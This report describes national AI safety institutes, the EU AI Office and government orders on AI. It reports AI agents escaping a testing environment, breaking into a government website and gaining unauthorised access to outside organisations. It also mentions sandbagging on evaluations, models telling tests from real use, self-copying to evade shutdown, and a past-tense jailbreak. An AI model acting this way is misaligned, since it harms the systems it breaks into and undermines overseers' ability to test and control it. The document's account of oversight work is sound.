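# National AI Safety Institutes and Government Orders on AI Safety

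## Why governments began testing AI models

An AI safety institute is a public body whose technical staff study and test the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, usually without any power to regulate it. The United Kingdom announced the first in late October 2023, the United States announced the second a few days later, and Japan and several others followed. Some governments have also issued orders on advanced AI, which are instructions from a president, minister or agency that take effect without a new vote in the legislature. Governments have turned to institutes and orders because a few companies build the technology and know much more about it than any government does.

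### Frontier models and evaluations

The AI models in question are general-purpose, meaning that they can write text and computer code, answer questions in biology or law, and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. An older system might do only one job, such as reading number plates. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on general-purpose models. Developers have these models learn patterns from very large amounts of data instead of programming them line by line, and cannot always predict what abilities will result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so an outside scientist who doubts a company's account of its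 model cannot simply build another one to check.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the frontier as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and includes some narrower systems that could also do harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. This is a sensible description but inconvenient for lawmakers, because a rule has to specify which models it covers. Some rules use a training compute threshold, but Bengio and colleagues point out that this misses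 the capability developers can now add by letting a model use more computing power while it answers.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A benchmark scores the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, such as expert-level questions about laboratory work. In red-teaming, specialists try to trick the model into helping with something its developer has trained it to refuse. Researchers have got past safeguards just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

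Passing an evaluation does not prove that a model is safe. Testers cannot try every use, benchmark scores poorly predict behaviour in the real world, and models have become better at telling a test from real use. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, the government ruled out declaring any system "safe" and promised only better-informed decisions and some early warning.

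### The case against relying on developers

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and argued that governments "should not rely on them marking their own homework". The first claim was a slight exaggeration, since academics and some private firms were also working on evaluation, but most tests of the most advanced systems did happen inside the companies that built them.

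According to the founding paper, developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality, and no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work, a tester has to know what works, and governments have good reasons not to share that knowledge with developers.

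A firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, as Bengio and colleagues note, while much of the harm from a bad model may fall on people who never bought it. Developers also withhold much relevant information, such as what data they used for training and what problems came up along the way. Some of this secrecy legitimately protects trade secrets and security, but it can also hide bad practice, and outsiders cannot tell the difference.

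Not all of these reasons require a government laboratory. A university or a private auditor could supply a common standard and an independent check, much as accountants do for company finances. Only the argument from secret knowledge requires the state, and it covers a fairly narrow range of risks, mainly weapons and cyberattacks. That may be part of why governments have increasingly focused on those risks.

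### Misuse, loss of control and social harms

Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm. The usual concern is biological weapons. In 2025 several developers tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, and added extra safeguards. Cyberattacks raise a similar problem, but the ability to find vulnerabilities that helps criminals break into software also helps its owners repair it. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

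Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, a model might copy itself onto other computers without permission and then work around its operators' attempts to shut it down. This is the most disputed of the risks, and Sunak himself told his audience that some experts think it will never happen. The evidence so far concerns behaviors that could contribute to a loss of control. In experiments, for instance, models have performed worse in evaluations than they do elsewhere, which is called sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control, but their evidence predates December 2025 and is too old to settle whether the same is true of models from late 2026.

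Social harms arise from ordinary use, without an attacker or a loss of control over the system. The usual example is bias, such as when an employer uses AI to sort job applications and it ranks women below equally qualified men. Other social harms include manipulation, invasions of privacy and the loss of public trust in information. In the founding paper for its AI Safety Institute, the UK government mentioned chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions or given biased advice.

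The distinction affects how an institute staffs and schedules its tests. Weapons tests require experts, such as chemists, with security clearance, and ideally take place before a model is released. Biased treatment of job applicants may show up only after release, in data on how people use the system, and finding it takes different expertise.

### From a taskforce to two summits

The British effort began mainly as a plan to build and adopt AI. On 24 April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model), modelled on its Covid vaccines taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would fund infrastructure and public procurement so that Britain could build "sovereign" capabilities and adopt the technology widely. Safety mattered chiefly because people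 would not adopt technology they did not trust. In September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a written statement to the UK Parliament. By late October Sunak was presenting the same £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided, and he announced that the UK would establish an AI Safety Institute. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described the institute as a more permanent structure for the taskforce.

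A week after Sunak's announcement, on 1 and 2 November 2023, ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through misuse or failures of control, and that its developers had a particularly strong responsibility to test it. They also agreed to the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report.

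The United States announced its institute at the same time. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has long developed technical standards. The announcement linked the institute to an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, that President Biden had signed that week.

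A smaller agreement mattered more to the institutes than the Declaration. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that "like-minded governments" and AI companies would work together on testing new models before release. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* reports that 11 countries joined this arrangement, along with leading developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies' promise was voluntary. By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open up their models had not yet given the UK institute access before release, according to press reports cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

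The second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, was more specific about which risks would count as severe. In the ministerial statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 countries and the EU named two dangerous abilities: giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deception or by replicating without approval. They planned to work with companies and researchers to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Ten countries and the EU also said they intended to form a network of institutes. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that sixteen companies signed separate safety commitments. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the ministerial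 statement.

The Seoul summit had already made "innovation" and "inclusivity" official goals alongside safety. The next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and the British government declined to sign its joint text. That same week, Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". In June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

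Carvao (2025) interprets the American renaming as a real change of priorities, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competition. In Britain, the clearest cut was to work on social harms. The founding paper had listed biased outputs among the institute's evaluation priorities, but the government now stated that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Misuse remained a priority and, if anything, received more attention, since the renamed institute was given a new team for criminal misuse. The emphasis on innovation was partly a return to the language used when the British taskforce began in April 2023.

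### Testing, setting standards and regulating

People often speak of these bodies as if they policed AI companies. Mostly they cannot, and it helps to keep three jobs apart.

A testing body measures how a product performs. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, crashes new cars and publishes star ratings. A bad rating embarrasses the manufacturer and may reduce its sales, but Euro NCAP cannot take the car off the road. A standards body publishes a common way of doing something. The International Organization for Standardization defines the size of A4 paper so that one firm's paper fits another firm's printer, but selling other sizes is legal. A regulator can legally require companies to comply with its decisions. In the United States, a company may not market a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

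Testing, standard-setting and regulation overlap. Legislators can write a voluntary standard into law, and regulators can demand tests. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, describes light-touch standards procedures in Japan and the United States. In the European Union, it says, a comparable body sets standards that feed into regulation. The UK institute began by focusing on testing. The UK government said in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The American institute, housed in NIST, was to combine testing with standards work.

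Critics immediately questioned the value of testing without enforcement powers. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre observed that Sunak had objected to companies marking their own homework, yet seemed content to let them continue. Sunak's defence was that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that this was too bleak and ignored years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. Both men had a point, arguably because they had different risks in mind. Researchers knew a fair amount about bias in systems already in use, but rather little about how the next frontier model might help someone build a weapon.

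Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is made worse by the speed of AI development, since the best models improve from month to month and major legislation typically takes years. Founding an institute does not fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using information up to August 2026 and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

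Two questions therefore need answering. How do the bodies differ in what they may do, how they get access to models, and how far they depend on the goodwill of companies and politicians? And what can a government achieve by issuing orders without a new law, particularly when a company does not want to cooperate?

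## What counts as an AI safety institute

Governments have given the name "AI safety institute" to quite different organisations, including a laboratory with a large research staff, a university centre and a small team in an industry ministry. Other bodies do much of the same work under different names. This makes it harder for a government that wants an institute to know what it is copying, and for the international network of institutes to decide which bodies to admit.

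### The first wave

In October 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tried to define an AI safety institute by comparing the bodies that then existed in seven jurisdictions. It identified the UK, US and Japanese institutes as a "first wave", all heavily influenced by the process that led to the Bletchley summit, and based its definition on what they shared. A first-wave institute is a technical body inside government with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

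IAPS gave a reason for each part. A government body can get sensitive information from other agencies, and companies have some reason to cooperate with it because refusing might lead to stricter rules. Technical work attracts good researchers. The American institute, for example, hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback. A narrow mandate leaves AI in hospitals or banks to the agencies that already supervise them. A body without regulatory power needs fewer procedures and gets into fewer political fights.

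Three cases are a small base for a definition, and IAPS itself called its account a simplified snapshot. It treated the EU AI Office as a different kind of body from the same period as the first wave, and said Singapore and Canada might be similar to the first three. It thought France might begin a second wave that gave more weight to innovation. This forecast was about half right, because the emphasis on innovation did spread but also reached the first wave, as the renaming of the US center in 2025 showed.

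### Research, standards and cooperation

According to IAPS, the institutes do research, work on standards and cooperate with others. Evaluations play a part in all of this.

The research consists mostly of building evaluations and making them more reliable, so that the results can inform decisions. Some institutes also pay outsiders to do research. By October 2024, only the UK institute had published significant work on specific evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans. The Japanese institute was one of the three behind the definition, but it already fit it poorly because it had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

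Standards work turns tests and good practice into common procedures. IAPS distinguishes developing a standard from setting one. An institute develops a standard by working out good practice and writing it down, as the American institute did in 2024 with draft guidance on managing the risk of misuse. It sets a standard by getting others to adopt the text, sometimes as a binding rule. Only the American and European bodies had concrete plans to set standards, while the UK left this to a separate AI Standards Hub. A standard can spread without legal force, as when Japan aligned its AI guidelines for business with a risk framework from NIST. Critics object that organisations such as ISO already write standards. The reply is that those organisations are slow, and that an institute can lend them money and specialists.

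Institutes make cooperation agreements with companies, outside researchers and other governments. They exchange testing methods and sometimes information from developers. Sharing developers' information is delicate, because a company willing to show one government an unreleased model may not want other governments to learn the details.

### Institutes that rely on other organisations

The requirement that an institute be a government body is harder to apply when a university centre does the work. In May 2024, Singapore designated an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute. The centre dates from 2022, and its main task is research. Singapore made the designation by administrative decision, without a special statute. IAPS counted the centre as a repurposed government body, which is fair as regards its funding and mandate, although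 it is based at a university.

Canada set aside C$50 million for an institute in April 2024 and launched it that November within the federal industry ministry, without a statute of its own. The institute mainly researches the risks of advanced AI. Much of this research is done through CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics, and the National Research Council, a government laboratory.

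If a government sets the mandate, pays for the work and receives the results, it seems pedantic to exclude an institute because a professor runs the experiments. However, the best reason for governments to do some of the testing themselves was that it needs secret knowledge, which is hard to protect at a university.

France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, was created in early 2025. It links existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and has no separate legal structure. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with the economy ministry. Its main task is to coordinate the members' work on evaluating AI models and their risks to national security.

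*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that India was still consulting on an institute in October 2024. In January 2025 the government announced one with a "hub and spoke" design under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry. Universities and other partners carry out the projects, and the institute has no statutory basis. Its main task is safety research suited to Indian languages and conditions. This fits what IAPS had heard from people in India, who accepted that safety mattered but were mostly thinking about health, education and agriculture.

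These two cases fit the word "body" only loosely. A network can reasonably count as an institute if somebody is responsible for the common programme and specialists carry it out. If the members only continue their earlier work, the network is not an institute, whatever its name. IAPS had this doubt about a Chinese network in 2024. It found relatively little government involvement and could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects it advertised.

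### Later institutes and wider mandates

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. It mainly evaluates AI models and studies their risks. Unlike most of the others, it has a statutory basis in the country's framework law on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The blog hey.paris argues that Australia needs something similar, because the American institute existed at the discretion of the executive and changed its mission when the executive changed. A statute makes a body harder to abolish, but ministers can usually still change its budget and leadership.

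Kenya has the weakest claim to an AI safety institute. It belongs to the international network, along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, but membership shows only that a government takes part in joint work. A member may have no laboratory, budget or mandate at home, so membership alone is not enough to count Kenya as having an institute.

Australia announced its institute in November 2025 as part of a national AI plan. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has no statute of its own. ABC News (2026) reported that its first head, the philosopher and air force reservist Kate Conroy, started in May 2026, and that the government had provided A$29.9 million over four years. By July the institute was working with the Gradient Institute on the risks of interacting AI agents, and with the national science agency,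 CSIRO, on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act on their users' goals and values.

The Australian mandate is much broader than those of the first wave. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists its goals as testing new models and applications, helping regulators respond to harms, and shaping how AI is developed and governed in Australia's interests. The national plan assigns it both "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how developers train them, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses an AI system. Its work could therefore cover both biological weapons and faulty bank chatbots.

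Australia's institute has a broad mandate for a budget of about A$7.5 million a year. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, puts Singapore's budget at around A$11 million a year and Canada's at around A$50 million over five years, while the UK allocated its institute around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ABC News that the Australian institute would have to choose its focus carefully. Its mandate may therefore be narrower in practice than the official description.

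Another problem for Australia is that, unlike the UK and US, it builds no frontier models. As hey.paris points out, an institute that first sees a model after its worldwide release documents risks more than it prevents them. The Australian institute now has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, which should help, although such agreements don't necessarily include access before release.

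### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the hardest to classify, because it does an institute's work and also enforces the EU's AI Act, which gives it powers over companies. According to the OECD, the European Commission set it up as part of the Commission by a decision of 24 January 2024. The office develops tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, and represents the EU in the network of institutes. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, one of which handles AI safety. Others deal with compliance, robotics, innovation, health, and AI "for societal good".

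The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, for systems that the same provider builds on them, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities deal with most other systems, so IAPS overstated the Office's role when it wrote in 2024 that the Office regulates the whole AI market in the EU.

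Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to compel companies to cooperate. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how its powers build up:

- It can require a developer to hand over technical documents and other information.
- If that is not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including source code.
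- If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. No first-wave institute had comparable powers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a Commission spokesman publicly reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

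The European Commission's AI Office has rather few people for its job. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

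### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The argument for keeping the two apart goes roughly like this:

1. A good test needs things that only the developer can supply, such as early access to the model and frank answers about its weaknesses.
2. Companies share more with a body that cannot punish them, because anything they tell a regulator might later count against them.
3. The findings are useful even if nobody can enforce them, since the developer can fix a fault and ministers can prepare for it.
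4. So a government will learn more, and perhaps prevent more harm, if its testers have no power over the companies.

American aviation works partly on this principle. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences.

It is hard to dispute that an institute needs the developer's help. The argument also depends on the claim that companies share more with a body that has no power over them, and the evidence for that is mixed. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the American institute, which could not have forced them to. Anthropic also let the UK institute evaluate Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. But according to press reports in April 2024, most of the developers had not given the UK institute early access, though the institute denied this. A lack of powers is evidently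 not enough to make companies share what they have.

Companies may also cooperate with a weak body because they fear a stronger one. IAPS thought that the risk of tougher enforcement had probably helped the institutes negotiate access. If so, the argument for separation relies on a regulator, or at least the prospect of one. Pilot reporting also relies on a regulator, which generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Without penalties, the waiver would give pilots no reason to report.

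The claim that findings are useful without enforcement is weaker. A company can decline a test, grant access too late for testing to matter, or release the model despite a bad result. Most developers do not want to release a model that helps people make nerve agents, and will fix such a fault when they learn of it. But if the fix is expensive and a competitor is about to launch, a tester can only advise the developer to make it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the UK institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

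Australia no longer plans to rely on AI companies' goodwill. Shortly before it planned its institute in 2025, it dropped proposals for a single AI law and a central AI regulator. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. On 10 November, the government announced that it would create a regulator. According to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the regulator would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, including a requirement to report incidents quickly. The institute would remain a separate body. These are still plans, and the government has not yet said how large the penalties would be.

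The EU combined the two roles from the start, so it should be a good test of the argument. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links these requests to two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered some documents, but the Office judged them insufficient.

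This fits both sides of the argument. Perhaps the companies held back because the Office could fine them, as supporters of separation would predict. Or perhaps companies tend to hold back about embarrassing incidents whoever is asking, and the Office differed only in being able to insist. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the same companies gave a body without those powers after the same incidents. Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not enforce the AI Act. This slightly favours separation, but the agency would be an obvious choice anyway because the model is good at hacking.

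Formal powers don't guarantee an answer either. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, and a right to inspect source code has limited use without enough people who can understand the code.

Separating the institute from the regulator seems most sensible for testing before release, when the developer has its own reasons to find faults early. It is a poor way to learn about incidents, because the company may already know what went wrong and want to keep it private. Australia's plan roughly follows this division, but White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would coordinate with the institute on technical oversight. If the institute passes on whatever it learns, companies will presumably treat it as part of the regulator. Clear limits on what the two may share would matter more than making them separate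 bodies.

### A definition that fits the cases

An AI safety institute is broadly defined as a public body whose technical staff study and test the risks of advanced AI. The definition still works in these cases if it also requires this work to be the body's main task.

This definition is looser than the IAPS definition in several ways. "Public" refers to who sets the mandate and pays for the work, so Singapore's university centre qualifies. The "body" can be a network with a common programme, as in France and India, and the technical staff can work for its partners. The mandate can include everyday harms, as in Australia, as long as advanced AI remains central. The name doesn't matter, so the UK institute and the US center still qualify after dropping the word "safety". Institutes typically lack regulatory power, but one would still qualify if a parliament gave it a legal right to see models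 before release.

The EU AI Office as a whole falls outside the definition because its main task is to implement and enforce a law. Its safety unit does the work of an institute, so the Office's seat in the international network is reasonable. Australia's planned regulator also falls outside the definition, as does its Office of AI, which the government set up in July 2026 to coordinate the design of AI standards and legislation. Private evaluation firms and university laboratories without a government mandate do not count, however good their tests are. The Chinese network, as IAPS described it in 2024, did not qualify either, and Kenya's membership of the international network does not by itself show that it has an institute.

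## The UK institute: a research laboratory inside government

The UK institute fits the definition more easily than any other body because it employs scientists who design tests, run them and publish the results. Britain built the laboratory inside a ministry instead of relying on universities or a network of existing bodies. The researchers have public money, help from the security agencies and ready access to the prime minister, but they have no legal right to access any AI model.

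### Place in government and leadership

The AI Security Institute has no statute of its own. Its website describes it as a directorate, or division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers created and renamed it without a new law, and could close it the same way.

The reference to DSIT may be out of date. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), and by the autumn Britain had a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and a Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The institute's website still named DSIT on 30 November. No statute fixes the institute's place in government, so ministers can decide which department it belongs to.

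The institute's influence on the prime minister has depended largely on individuals. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would step back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit in the prime minister's office that is separate from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute. Ollie Ilott leads the new taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). It may compete with the institute for the prime minister's attention, or perhaps support it, since Leung works for both.

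The institute has also changed directors. In mid-2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By September Henry de Zoete was director, and in late November he and Nate Burnikell wrote to Burnham as the institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The chief scientist listed in mid-2026, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

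Some of the people in charge used to work for companies whose models the institute tests. This is hard to avoid when so few people know how to do the work, and it probably makes the tests better. It is also a reason for close outside scrutiny, which Parliament has sometimes found difficult. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request to meet the institute had not been confirmed until that week.

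### Money, staff and computers

The AI Security Institute reports its funding as a flat rate of £66 million per financial year. This is roughly consistent with the 2025 spending review, which allocated around A$460 million (about £230 million), or between three and four years of funding at that rate.

The institute's budget is large for an AI safety institute, perhaps 15 times what Australia spends in a year, but small by the standards of the AI industry. It would not pay for one frontier model, so the institute has to study models that others have built.

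The institute had more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it hired them at lower salaries than private companies pay. Some presumably came because the institute has access to unreleased models from several competing companies, which no single company can offer. If so, losing that access would make it harder to keep staff as well as to run tests.

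The institute also has priority access to shared public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion in total. These national facilities include Isambard-AI in Bristol, which the trade association techUK (2024) described before its completion as having thousands of GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run. Public computers are especially useful for studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the learned numbers ("weights") that make them work. The most capable closed models usually stay on their developers' own machines.

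The institute also funds outside researchers. It reports more than £15 million in grants for work on reducing the risks of AI, but does not say on the same page how many years this covers. Grants let the institute draw on academics who would never join a government department, and on people outside Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry about overstretching the technical staff, and give "becoming a research funder" as an example of what the institute should avoid. It already is one, though still fairly small. Their objection has some merit, because judging proposals takes the time of the same specialists who test models. But it seems unwise to rely only on one team in London for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

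### What the researchers study

The institute describes its research through a list of example questions, and its job advertisements show some of the teams behind them. Grouped by risk, the programme looks like this:

- **Cyberattacks.** Researchers measure how much AI systems can help an attacker. A Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team works on this.
- **Chemistry and biology.** A separate team covers these risks, for which the secret knowledge held by governments matters most.
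- **Loss of control.** This takes up the largest share of the published list. Alignment research asks whether a system behaves as its developers intend. Control research asks how to oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned, for example by having a second system check its actions. Work on autonomy tests whether models can do AI research by themselves, copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them.
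- **Safeguards.** A red team tries to get past the protections that developers have built in.
- **Effects on society.** One strand studies how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, and another how society can cope as essential sectors adopt AI.

Alignment and control rest on different assumptions. A company that had solved alignment would hardly need control. Since nobody has solved it, control researchers look for measures that would still work if a model were trying to get around them.

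The institute publishes much of its software as well as its findings. Its evaluation framework, Inspect, is freely available. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it, including some in the United States. Shared software makes it easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test, which partly addresses the 2023 complaint that safety research followed no common standard.

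Some of the AI Security Institute's research compares models with one another instead of testing whether a particular one is safe. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking abilities of leading open and closed models, measuring the gap by how much earlier a frontier closed model of similar ability came out. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

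This matters because a closed model's developer can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and correct mistakes, while an open model's developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. If the estimate is right, restricting a closed model's hacking abilities gives defenders about half a year to repair their systems before anyone can download a comparable open model. A ministry could use this estimate for planning, and no single company has much reason to produce it. The trend is less certain, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models.

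The institute has also run large experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive in general, and published them in *Science*. These experiments are relevant to whether the institute's change of name in 2025 changed its work.

### Did the new name change the work?

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would set up its criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The team's work would include the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. Its work would not cover bias or freedom of speech.

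Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. Both had an interest in reassuring the staff, so their statements are worth checking against the institute's programme before and after the announcement.

The 2023 founding paper set four priorities for evaluation: abilities that people could use to do harm, effects on society, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of control. All four are recognisable in the 2026 programme. The inclusion of loss of control is the most telling, because a government concerned only with catching criminals and spies could have dropped it. In his statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

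The institute's research on society narrowed after it was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Work on persuasion continued, and the institute was advertising for an engineering lead on human influence in October 2026. Bias, however, is missing from its current list of research areas. The 2025 change therefore reduced its attention to harms such as biased hiring systems but had little effect on its work on rogue AI.

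Crime, the main addition, is also missing from that list, although the list is presented only as a set of examples. Crime has not visibly displaced the older subjects, but this isn't enough to conclude that the new team has achieved little.

AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. The announcement said the partnership's purpose was to assess risks, which is different from helping the armed forces use AI. The UK institute has since moved closer to day-to-day security work, though. In October 2026 the government said the institute would work with the cyber security centre and the digital ministry to help develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New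 AI Security Plans*). That year's incidents probably had more to do with this change than the institute's name did.

Kyle was therefore mostly right about the research and wrong about bias. The larger change on 14 February may have been in the government's relations with AI companies. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services and promote economic growth. A different government unit negotiated the agreement, but ministers were now courting a company whose models their institute was supposed to test impartially.

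### Plans for a legal right of access

A statute could protect the institute from abolition or give it a right to see models. The 2026 proposals mostly concern access to models.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, as Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Two years later there was still no such law, and in September 2026 the voluntary arrangement broke down temporarily when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and Burnham then faced questions about it in the Commons. The companies restored access after 17 days, according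 to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in early September that ministers were already exploring a power to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Ministers did not agree on how far to go or which risks to address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). The bill available to them was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and mainly concerns the security of essential services and their digital suppliers.

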